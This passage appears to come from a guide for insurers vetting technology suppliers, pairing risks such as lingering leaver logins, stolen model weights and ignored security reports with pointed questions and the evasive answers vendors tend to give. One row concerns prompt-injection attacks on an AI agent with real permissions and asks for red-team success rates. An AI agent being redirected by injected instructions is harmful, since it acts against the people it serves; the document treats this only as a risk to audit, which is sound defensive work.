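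| Former employee's login still works | What was the longest delay in closing a leaver's account last year? | "We remove access in a timely manner" |
| Prompt injection in an agent | Has anyone attacked an agent with the permissions ours will have, and how many attempts succeeded? | Results for a chatbot that can't send mail |
| Stolen weights | Who can export the weights, including any version trained on our data, and has anyone tested whether you would notice? | A SOC 2 report and nothing more |
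| Ignored reports | How many security reports did you reject last year, and did anyone independent recheck a sample? | An average reply time |

The insurer should ask first about suppliers and rejected reports, because the standard documents are least likely to mention failures there. If the contract allows it, one of the insurer's engineers can partly check the answer about code flaws by trying the two-account test for a missing ownership check.
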